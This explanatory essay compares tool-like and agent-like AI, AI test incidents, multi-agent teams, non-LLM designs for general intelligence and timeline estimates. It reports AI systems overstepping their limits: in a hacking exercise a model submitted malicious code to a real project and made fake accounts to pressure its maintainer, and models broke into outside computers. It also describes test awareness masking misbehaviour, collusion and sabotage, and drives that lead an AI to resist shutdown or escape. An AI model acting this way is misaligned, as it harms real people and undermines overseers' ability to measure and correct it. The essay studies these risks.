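*What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"?*, a forum post, describes a tool as a system that finds the best answer without also choosing the presentation that will most influence the reader. Drexler makes a similar distinction for advice. Suppose treatment A works for 90 per cent of patients who follow it, but only half of patients would agree to it. Treatment B works for 60 per cent, and 90 per cent would agree. A system that maximises cures recommends B, because it would cure 54 per cent of patients and A would cure 45 per cent. That system could cure even more by learning to pressure patients. A system that compares only the results when patients follow the advice recommends A and has no reason to pressure anyone. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing, as has happened with chatbots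 trained on users' ratings.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tools because an AI that only advises people will be less efficient and less valuable than one that acts. The essay also argues that it will be less intelligent, because an agent trained by reinforcement learning can improve how it learns. The difference in speed can be large. An agent can finish a job of 200 five-second steps in about 17 minutes, but the same job takes nearly seven hours if a person spends two minutes approving each step.

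Drexler accepts that people will give AI control where speed matters, as in trading or combat. He argues that quality matters more than speed for large decisions, and that senior people will want to keep their authority. In the example, somebody could approve the plan at the start and check the result at the end, and the job would take only 21 minutes. That seems a sensible compromise and is close to how people now use coding agents. But nobody checks the 200 steps in between, so the system is an agent for those 17 minutes.

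The market so far supports Branwen's view. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. It also argues that training AI to be effective tends to make it more driven, whatever its makers intend. Drexler's claim about incentives still partly holds, because he always allowed for agents with bounded tasks, and most agents on sale are of that kind.

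A tool could recommend that its owner let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes an owner asking a tool for the best plan that uses the owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act. The owner can refuse, but a company that is falling behind its competitors might not refuse.

In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) agrees with Drexler that AI services will outdo people at many things before any single system outdoes them at everything. But he doubts that the services will stay separate, and expects them to converge on something more like one agent with goals. He adds that Drexler's model may not describe the later period when AI becomes truly dangerous, even if it is right about the first stage of AI development.

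Drexler concedes much of this in his report. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and thinks somebody will probably build AGI unless others actively prevent it. He hopes the world will by then have good enough security services to contain it. This is much weaker than claiming that general agents are pointless, and it depends on defenders using the services at least as well as everyone else does.

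### What tests can miss

Small releases and careful testing reveal only faults that appear while someone is looking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gave several of them a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The models had internet access, and some of their safeguards were off. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

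The behaviour caused no real-world harm, but *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) considers it important beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. The behaviour also counts against Drexler's argument that a bounded task keeps a system's behaviour within bounds, since the task was only to retrieve one protected piece of data.

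*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in a simulation. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded without good grounds that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

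XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being tested. In November, Anthropic published results from an automated audit that looked for signs of test awareness in Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the audit linked test awareness to a particular choice the model made. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company gave little indication of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

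A model that can recognise tests could overstep its limits much more often than testers measure. Suppose it oversteps in 5 per cent of the cases it treats as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises four tests out of five, testers will measure a rate of 1 per cent. This is a reason to distrust laboratory tests, and it strengthens the argument for small releases, since ordinary use would reveal the true rate.

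Somebody still has to notice a fault before it can be fixed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into other organisations' computers during tests that were supposed to be offline. One happened in January 2026, but a first search of 141,000 transcripts missed it, and the company found it only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, so developers can search for such faults on a huge scale once they know what to look for.

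### The forecast and the agent teams of 2026

By late 2026, teams of AI agents were dividing up work much as Drexler had described. A striking example is the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic published in September. It took dozens of agents 11 days, with a researcher directing them and a special platform to track the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents then produced a new proof, a seventh the length of the first, in 28.7 hours without the platform or a researcher directing them.

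One agent was the lead and 999 were helpers. The company gave them 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the usual route and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof. The lead had instructions to split up the problem and assign the parts to the helpers, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. A program called Lean checked each step of the proofs. Martin calls this a toy experiment, and the agents had a good deal of help from the earlier work. But the company gave them no guidance on how to organise themselves apart from assigning the roles of lead and helper.

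The division of labour resembles the one Drexler described, but all 1,000 agents ran the same general model, and only their instructions made one the lead and the others helpers. Drexler had doubted that a single undifferentiated system would be the best way to provide very different services, because neural networks in 2019 had trouble applying what they learned in one game to a similar one. That forecast was wrong for work with text and code. Even separate products may share a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, sold with different safeguards.

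Experiments with agent teams support both Drexler and Ngo, but so far they favour Drexler's bounded services. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, and do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The company's experiments also produced collusion and sabotage.

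But Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues found in *Worse Together* (2026) that one agent serving a whole group did better than a separate agent for each person. They tested models from three companies in four everyday settings, such as sharing a budget or ordering food together, and the single agent did better in all of them. Appointing a leader helped the separate agents share a budget. If these results carry over to real use, customers will have a reason to prefer the more unified systems that Ngo expected.

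### Which safety claims survive

Development and use are still mostly separate. An agent that calls a finished model doesn't change the model's weights, so the company can test one version and know that every customer gets the same one. But the agents' notes change during a job, and a mistaken note can mislead later agents.

Drexler's claim that a service would lack abilities it didn't need no longer holds. Any of the 999 helpers could have written a sales pitch or tried to break into a computer. Their instructions and a set of barriers outside the model kept them to mathematics. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet access. A second program checked every command before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. Drexler also recommended outside limits, but as an addition to narrow components, whereas now they have to provide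 most of the protection. The AISI incident happened when one of those barriers, the block on internet access, was missing.

The claim about independent checks holds only where the checker is different in kind. In the drug example, suppose the three toxicity checkers are copies of one model. Each still misses 10 per cent of the toxic molecules, but half of those mistakes come from a blind spot they all share. Together they let through about 250 toxic molecules instead of 5, and adding a thousand more copies would not bring the number below 250. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem didn't have this problem because Lean is not a language model and doesn't share the agents' blind spots. Nothing like Lean exists for toxicity or legal advice, so a company that wants independent checks there needs people, laboratory tests or models with a different origin.

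Using copies of one model also lets a commercial objective for one service affect the others. If companies had trained each service separately, a habit of flattery learned from customers would have stayed in the service that talks to them. When the same model also plans the work, writes the code and checks the results, the habit can affect all of those jobs. A correction can also affect all of them, so the developer has to make it only once.

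## Designs for general intelligence that do not start from language models

Companies now run many of their AI services on a few language models, and several prominent researchers think such models will never become AGI. They point out that a released model doesn't keep learning from the tasks it performs, that its information about the physical world comes mostly from text and pictures, and that it may not be able to go far beyond its training data.

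LeCun, Sutton and Goertzel are each trying to build a system that overcomes at least one of these limits. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has described a fourth design, modelled on the brain, but he hopes nobody will build it until someone works out how to give it good motives.

### What language models can do in late 2026

It became much harder in 2026 to argue that LLMs can't go beyond their training data. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had long relied on. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The standard methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and computer scientists assumed that no method could get the exponent below 2. The paper lowers it to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic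 model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The improvement is tiny, but the model couldn't have copied the result from its training data, since researchers had assumed the opposite. In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

LLMs can also complete very long software tasks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, with one engineer supervising, translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days.

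LeCun used to argue that errors would prevent language models from producing long, correct answers. If each word has a probability e of making an answer wrong, and the model can't recover, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1 in 1,000, an answer of 10,000 words would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. The arithmetic is right, but an agent that can test its code and fix what fails can recover from errors.

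The models are still unreliable at some things that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. For comparison, a model with an independent 97 per cent chance on each of five tries would get all five right 86 per cent of the time (0.97⁵).

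Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This gives some support to LeCun's complaint about physical understanding, although a model can misread a picture without misunderstanding physics.

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020), an interview from shortly after GPT-3 came out, Goertzel made the bolder claim that larger GPT models would never understand language. By any practical test he was wrong, since their successors follow pages of instructions and turn informal mathematics into proofs that a computer can check. In the 2025 interview with Digital Disruption, he says he had used LLMs himself before breakfast to write about ten programs testing an algorithm he had made up. Each program would once have taken him half a day.

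Two defences of his judgement remain. One is that developers added reinforcement learning, images and tools to GPT models as well as making them larger, so nobody has tested what size alone would have achieved. The other is that real understanding requires experience of the things words refer to. That may be true, but if no behaviour could count against it, it doesn't predict that LLMs will fail at any particular task.

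### An LLM at the centre or as one component

Goertzel now thinks the main question is where the LLM belongs in a larger system. The two main options he described to Digital Disruption are to put the LLM at the centre, with tools and memory stores around it, and to put something else at the centre that uses the LLM as a "knowledge oracle". A third is to have no centre, only LLMs and other programs working together. He says most AGI researchers expect some combination of LLMs and other components, but disagree about whether the LLM will make up 80 per cent of it or 20.

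The leading products of late 2026 are all close to the first arrangement. In ChatGPT or Claude, the LLM controls when to search the web or run a program, and how to use the result. Theorem-proving systems give more control to another component, the proof checker Lean, which can reject anything the LLM writes, but the LLM still has to generate the steps. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem were all the same LLM, although the system might seem to have had no centre.

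In a system that combines an LLM with the proof checker Lean, the LLM uses nearly all the computing power, and Goertzel thinks that is why people focus on it. But a component's share of computing power can be a misleading measure of its importance, because without Lean nobody would know which of the proofs were correct.

### World models that predict abstract states

A world model predicts what will happen next, including what would happen if the system took a particular action. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them.

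LeCun thinks AI needs systems that learn by watching the world more than it needs bigger chatbots. In July, he argued that a child learns more this way than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He usually calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in 115 terabytes, slightly more than the text used to train a large LLM. Most of what a child sees in one second is nearly the same as in the second before, so the comparison exaggerates how much new information the child gets. LeCun replies that a system learning by prediction needs this kind of repetition.

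Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a design with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts future states. A cost module scores how undesirable each state is, and an actor looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The other two are a short-term memory and a "configurator" that prepares the rest for the task.

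Predicting video pixel by pixel works badly when several futures are possible. Suppose a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. A network trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting a half-bright ball on each side, which never happens. In a driving video, the network also has to predict details that hardly matter to the driver, such as the position of every leaf on the roadside trees.

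LeCun proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder turns each piece of video into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, uses the current piece's list to predict the next one's. Training penalises errors in the predicted list rather than in pixels, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details.

If the encoder gives every video the same list, the predictor is always right but learns nothing. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a second penalty that makes the lists spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. The model has only 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on one GPU. It plans up to 48 times as fast as world models built on much larger networks, and it can detect physically implausible events.

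Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained the largest JEPA predictor so far, with 8 billion weights. They kept an existing encoder fixed and trained the predictor on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours with a record of the robot's actions. To give the robot a task, somebody shows it a picture of the finished result, which the encoder turns into a list z. The planner imagines many sequences of actions and chooses the sequence a whose predicted outcome ẑ(a) is closest to the goal:

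a* = argmin ‖ẑ(a) − z‖₁.

The distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding entries. If the goal is (3, 1), an action sequence with the predicted outcome (2, 1) is at distance 1, and one with the predicted outcome (0, 2) is at distance 4, so the robot tries the first. For the largest model, planning several steps ahead takes several seconds on multiple GPUs.

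The abilities of these models appeared in a regular order as training used more computing power. They could first move the arm to a target, then do so while holding an object, and later get around an obstacle. No model could push an object towards a target with less than about 10²² operations of training. On a real robot arm, the models had the following success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
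|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5 | 0 | 53 |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | Image | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Image | 67 | 50 | 27 |

The two π models start from networks trained on text and images, then learn to control robots. Zholus and colleagues treat them as reference points rather than direct competitors because they received different instructions and had extra training on data from this type of robot. π₀.₅ failed completely at lifting, possibly because the word "lift" is rare in that data, which would show how relying on language can limit a robot. But RoboJEPA failed nearly three times out of four at the hardest task, and its fitted curves suggest that its prediction error is close to the lowest possible with the present training method and data.

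Systems that start from language have made progress with robots too. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that when Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. These tests differ too much from RoboJEPA's for the numbers to be compared, but they show that an LLM can be useful for physical work.

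蒋 cites an older experiment that seemed to show the opposite. A language model trained on directions for New York taxis gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour. It was trained only on lists of directions, so its failure is a poor guide to what the leading models can do now.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). AMI Labs says it wants to build controllable systems for fields such as industry, robotics and healthcare. In September 2026, its vice-president for world models said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Much of the best public evidence for LeCun's idea, including RoboJEPA, comes from Meta, the large company he left.

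Other companies use the term "world model" for something different. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes, the kind of detailed output LeCun wants to avoid predicting. Melanie Mitchell, whom 蒋 quotes, complains that the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks. She adds that nobody knows whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

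### Agents that learn from their own experience

Sutton's main objection to LLMs is that they learn from records of what people have said and done, and then stop learning. LeCun agrees that they stop learning. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI models "learn essentially *nothing*" once deployed. Human experts have to collect new data and train a new version.

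Sutton wants an agent that learns all the time from the results of its own actions. In the 1980s he developed one of the main methods for this, temporal-difference learning. Suppose a robot on its way to a charger expects the trip to take 10 minutes. After 2 minutes it finds a door closed and expects to need another 12, for a total of 14. It then raises its original estimate by a fraction of the 4-minute difference, say a tenth, to 10.4 minutes. The robot has learned from the closed door before reaching the charger, without anyone labeling data.

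In 2025, Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued that experience would replace human data as the main source of progress. VentureBeat quotes their prediction that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems". Their agents would learn from one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. They would act directly on their surroundings, and their rewards would come from what happened there rather than from a person's opinion of an answer.

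Ordinary neural networks get worse at learning new tasks when training continues for a long time. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* by training a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. It got 89 per cent right on an early task but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler network with a single layer. Regularly resetting a few of the least useful units allowed the network to keep learning. The team showed both the weakness and this partial cure on tasks much simpler than writing software.

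Dupoux and colleagues would combine LeCun's and Sutton's approaches. Their System A learns by observation, as an infant does before it can move around. System B learns by acting. System M controls when each is used and selects the data to learn from, which engineers now do by hand. Observation would reduce the amount of trial and error needed. For example, a robot that had already learned what falling looks like would need to fall fewer times. They propose to tune the starting state of the whole system by a process like evolution, in which each trial is an entire simulated life. This design is still a proposal, but in November 2026 NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) described a smaller step. LeCun helped develop a world model that corrects itself during planning when its surroundings differ from what it learned in training.

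The lack of continual learning is the limit that LLM developers have done least to overcome. An LLM agent can write notes and read them the next day, which is enough to remember that a door is locked, but practice does not change its weights. Developers have adopted another part of Sutton's programme by using reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, which lets a model learn from the results of its own attempts. However, this training happens before release and mostly uses tasks that the developers chose.

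Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. They call synthetic data, meaning training data generated by AI, "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. LLM developers have used plenty of it while their models improved rapidly, so it can't be a mistake in every respect. Oak Lab has yet to show that its alternative works at a comparable scale.

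### A design modelled on the brain

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns a model of the world. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains built-in drives such as hunger and a dislike of pain.

Suppose a toddler tastes cake for the first time. The Steering Subsystem detects sugar and sends a reward signal. The Learning Subsystem connects the reward with what the child was seeing and thinking, so the idea of going to the kitchen becomes attractive the next day. The child was born liking sugar but has learned to want cake from the kitchen. In an AGI of this kind, engineers would write the drives in code, and the system would learn almost everything else from experience.

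Humans are evidence that something like this can work, but nobody has built a machine version because nobody knows exactly how the cortex learns. Byrnes works on how to choose the drives, not on how the cortex learns. He wants the drives problem solved before anyone finds the learning method, partly because he expects such an AGI to arrive suddenly once someone does.

He expects that LLMs won't be able to do innovative science or found and run companies by themselves, though he is less certain than LeCun. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against his prediction about science, at least in fields where answers can be checked. Running a company for years remains a harder test because it requires the ability to learn on the job, as well as good judgement with little feedback, which is still a weakness of LLMs.

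A more literal way to copy the brain is whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. This would require recording every relevant part and knowing how each part behaves, but not understanding intelligence itself. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map doesn't include everything that determines how a neuron responds or how its connections change with learning. A successful emulation would have the goals of the person whose brain it copied, so the choice of person would determine whether those goals were reassuring or alarming.

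### Hyperon

OpenCog Hyperon is Goertzel's current design for AGI and the successor to his OpenCog system. It is built around a large knowledge graph of facts, rules and programs. Neural networks, a logic engine and evolutionary search read from and write to this graph, so that one method can continue where another gets stuck. One of the neural networks could be an LLM, which could, for example, turn articles into statements that the logic engine can use.

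The logic engine deals with statements that are only probably true. Suppose 90 per cent of flies with a certain gene (A) have high levels of a protein (B), and 80 per cent of flies with high levels of the protein live unusually long (C). Among all flies, 20 per cent have high levels and 30 per cent live that long. If the gene affects lifespan only through the protein, then

P(C|A) = P(B|A) P(C|B) + P(not B|A) P(C|not B).

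Among flies without high levels of the protein, (0.3 − 0.2 × 0.8)/0.8, or 17.5 per cent, live unusually long. The formula therefore gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.175, or about 74 per cent, that a fly with the gene will live unusually long. The engine can store this as a hypothesis for biologists to test, along with a measure of how much evidence supports it.

Evolutionary search generates many small programs, scores them on a task, keeps the best and makes new ones by changing and combining those. Because it doesn't begin with human examples, it could find a solution that nobody has written down.

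Goertzel hopes this combination will generalise beyond what anyone has taught it. The evidence so far is modest. In the interview with Digital Disruption, he mentions a logic engine that produced new hypotheses from a biology database, and researchers who used uncertain logic to control a small robot. He concedes that the alternative methods shown at his conferences haven't been scaled up or put to impressive use in products, but says that five years earlier there were almost no practical demonstrations.

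Scale is a serious problem for a system like Hyperon. A memory with a million statements contains about 500 billion pairs, and the logic engine can't try them all. It must predict which statements are worth combining, and LLMs have become very good at that kind of prediction. Systems that pair an LLM with the proof checker Lean already get much of the benefit of combining neural networks with logic. They have produced important new mathematics, while Hyperon has no comparable published result. The case for Hyperon now depends on subjects where no checker like Lean exists and reasoning under uncertainty matters more than proof.

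### Whether good objectives are easier to build in

Some of these designs have a clearer place to put an objective, but none of them solves the problem of what to put there.

An advantage of RoboJEPA is that its owner can change its goal without retraining it, because its knowledge is in the world model and its goal is in a picture. A company could use the same world model to stock shelves and to assist in a hospital, and neither use would change the weights. In an LLM, by contrast, training on customers' ratings changes the same weights that store its knowledge. AMI Labs similarly promises systems that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails".

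A more general agent needs more than a picture of the desired result, so LeCun's full design includes a cost module with two parts. The "intrinsic cost" is fixed and scores how bad each situation is, while the critic learns to predict future costs. The proposed costs include hunger, pain and boredom, along with social ones, such as a low cost when nearby people are happy.

Byrnes argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this design could easily produce a dangerous machine. An AI that wants to avoid hunger, meaning an empty battery, has a reason to make sure people can't stop it from recharging. A curious one has a reason to escape from owners who give it dull work. Removing those drives wouldn't solve the problem, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, and curiosity may be essential for learning.

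The social drives are also hard to specify. Suppose people label thousands of videos by whether anyone in them looks happy, and engineers train a network on those labels to serve as part of the AI's cost function. Byrnes points out that such an AI might score very well by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, as long as they kept thanking it.

A better planner makes a faulty score more dangerous because it can consider more plans. Suppose the score is accurate for almost every plan, but one plan in 10,000 is terrible and gets the highest possible score. A planner that considers ten plans has a 0.1 per cent chance of encountering such a plan. One that considers 100,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it. This requires no bad intention, because the planner's designers asked it to choose the plan with the highest score.

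*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's design that might deal with these problems. Nobody has built the full design, so nobody can test either argument on it yet. World models are also harder to supervise than LLMs. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that JEPA models output only lists of numbers, which people can't read. Zholus's team had to train a separate network to turn RoboJEPA's predictions into pictures. LLMs write down some of their reasoning in words, though these can be unreliable.

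Sutton and Silver would base rewards on measurable results. In one of their examples, an agent helping a user with fitness is rewarded according to the user's heart rate, sleep and number of steps. This would reduce the agent's incentive to flatter the user, but an agent rewarded only for steps could recommend ways to raise the count without walking more. They would also let users correct the reward when they are unhappy with the results, which brings back some of the problems of training on approval.

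Byrnes's own design has the same difficulty. He says it is an open question what code would make such an AI care about people. He argues that good motives won't appear by themselves, just as MuZero wouldn't start helping the ghosts in Pac-Man if its programmers set every reward to zero. Most people care about others, so a suitable set of drives must be possible. But some intelligent, competent people care about nobody else, so high intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives.

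In Hyperon, programmers could write the main goals into the graph as explicit statements, and people could inspect the steps the logic engine took from a goal to a plan. But a statement that the system should benefit people is useless until the system has a good concept of benefit, which it would have to learn from somewhere. LLMs have an advantage here, because the text they learn from contains many arguments about what is good for people. If Hyperon took its concept of benefit from an LLM, it could also inherit any changes that the LLM's commercial training had made to it.

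## What a new design would inherit from the present path

If AGI needs a new design, its developers will still work in an industry that companies have reorganised around language models. They may use the same data centres and tests, and language models will probably write much of their code. How much of this affects the new system will depend partly on how soon it arrives and how much computing it needs.

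### The age of the common ancestor

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the common inference that if LLMs can't become AGI, then AGI is far off. He compares AI designs to a family tree. All chatbots descend from the transformer of 2017, but the most recent ancestor that an LLM shares with a very different neural network may be the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network that he dates to 1967. He then asks which ancestor LLMs and AGI would share.

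Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, since the human brain is one, and probably deep learning, which he dates to 2010. LeCun also thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning, though not from LLMs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of LLMs, expects deep learning combined with something else. So the change still needed might be about as large as the invention of the transformer, or of deep learning.

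To estimate how long such a change will take, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, the rule that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. Suppose the last change of this size came T years ago, and today is equally likely to fall anywhere between that change and the next. If the whole interval is L years, T/L is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The wait is longer than t years if L is more than T + t, which means that T/L is less than T/(T + t). Therefore

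P(wait > t) = T/(T + t).

This is one half when t = T, so the median wait is as long as the time that has already passed. The chance that the change comes within t years is t/(T + t), which reaches a quarter when t = T/3. In 2026 this gives:

| Size of the change | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years |
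| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | about 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander gives the first two estimates. The third applies the same rule, assuming that AGI and LLMs share only the oldest of these ancestors.

Developing the new design would take time too. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks developers spent most of those years scaling up, which they have now done. A leading company willing to bet on a new design could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

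### When the timing rule fails

The physicist Richard Gott applied the rule to things as different as the Berlin Wall and the human species. Carlton Caves, also a physicist, criticised it in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). The rule gives a woman on her 50th birthday a one in two chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. It fails here because we already know roughly how long people live. Caves concludes that the rule is useful for prediction only when nothing is known about the time scale.

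In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord describes one way the rule can arise. Suppose breakthroughs have the same chance of happening every year, but nobody knows what it is. Every rate from zero up to some maximum K seems equally likely. The chance of going T years without a breakthrough, averaged over these rates, is

(1 − e^(−KT))/(KT).

When KT is large, this gives almost exactly Alexander's rule. Each year without a breakthrough is evidence against the higher rates, so the expected wait grows even though breakthroughs haven't become harder to make.

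The estimate depends heavily on the maximum rate. If changes as large as the transformer can't come more often than once a decade on average, the formula gives a 12 per cent chance of one in the next three years, instead of 25 per cent. History doesn't settle the rate. By Alexander's dates, deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron, and the transformer came only seven years after that. His list also leaves out backpropagation, and adding it would change the gaps.

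Alexander knows that the rule is crude. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), he defends it as a default for people who have no model of what drives AI progress, and admits that he doesn't know what its assumed distribution means for AI. He also thinks the growing number of researchers, and later AI itself, will bring the next breakthrough sooner than the rule predicts.

There are two other reasons to expect a longer wait. The next big change might not be the one that AGI needs. If only half of such changes would lead to AGI, the 25 per cent chance within three years falls to about 13 per cent. Alexander also expects the leading companies to avoid risky new designds for as long as LLMs keep improving with scale, which would make a breakthrough less likely during that time. His estimates are therefore too uncertain to plan around, but he is right that needing a new design does not guarantee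 that AGI is decades away.

If a new design arrived in three years, most of today's companies and data centres would still be in place. But similarity to LLMs alone wouldn't cause it to inherit a chatbot's dispositions, because the two would be derived from the same earlier design rather than the same set of weights.

### Superintelligence on a gaming computer

Byrnes expects a new design to draw much less on the work of today's companies. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack. His main evidence is the human brain, whose design must fit in our rather small genome. With that one design, humans invented farming, computers and rockets. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but he doesn't think an LLM trained without any grammatical language would do so.

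Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system from scratch will take something like one gaming GPU and less than a thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4. He thinks that once the design is doing anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of further research and no more than about two calendar years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs, the same step takes millions of person-years. In 2025 Byrnes thought the new design was "probably" 5 to 25 years away, but added that nobody knows.

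The developers would have little reason to sell anything, because they wouldn't need investors to pay for a data centre and an engineer preparing a product could be improving the system instead. Superintelligence might arrive before they had finished testing. Commerce would hardly have shaped it, but Byrnes still considers this a terrifying way to begin. Nobody would have experience with similar systems, and he expects such an AI to be indifferent to people unless someone first works out how to prevent that.

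A commenter on Byrnes's essay objects that a weaker version of the new design would come first, running on a large cluster of computers, and that to get useful results sooner, developers would probably combine it with LLMs or train it to imitate people. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody would use far more computing to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research.

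They also disagree about AlphaZero, which Byrnes uses as an analogy. He thinks the hard part was reaching the level of a skilled human, and that going far beyond it took very little extra work. The reply estimates that going far beyond it takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. If the first version of the new design ran on one GPU, its developers could easily rent 300, but if it already filled a data centre, they might have to wait years for enough chips. So the disagreement depends heavily on how inefficient the first working version is.

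RoboJEPA, the largest test of LeCun's design, fits the reply better. It came from Meta, a large company, and the researchers built it on an existing encoder instead of starting from scratch. But RoboJEPA isn't a brain-like AGI, so it doesn't rule out a later design that needs very little computing.

If developers combine a new design with an LLM, as Goertzel plans, the AGI could include weights that customers' ratings have changed. Developers could avoid this by using a model that has only been pretrained, though it would be more awkward to work with.

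### Whether safety lessons would carry over

Developers on the commercial path have learned much about how AI misbehaves, but these lessons may not apply to a different design. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argued that the fear of AGI comes from what we know about people, who can plan in secret and deceive others to get what they want. Researchers had found little of this in LLMs, which Ruthenis took as evidence that LLMs were not AGI rather than that AGI would be safe.
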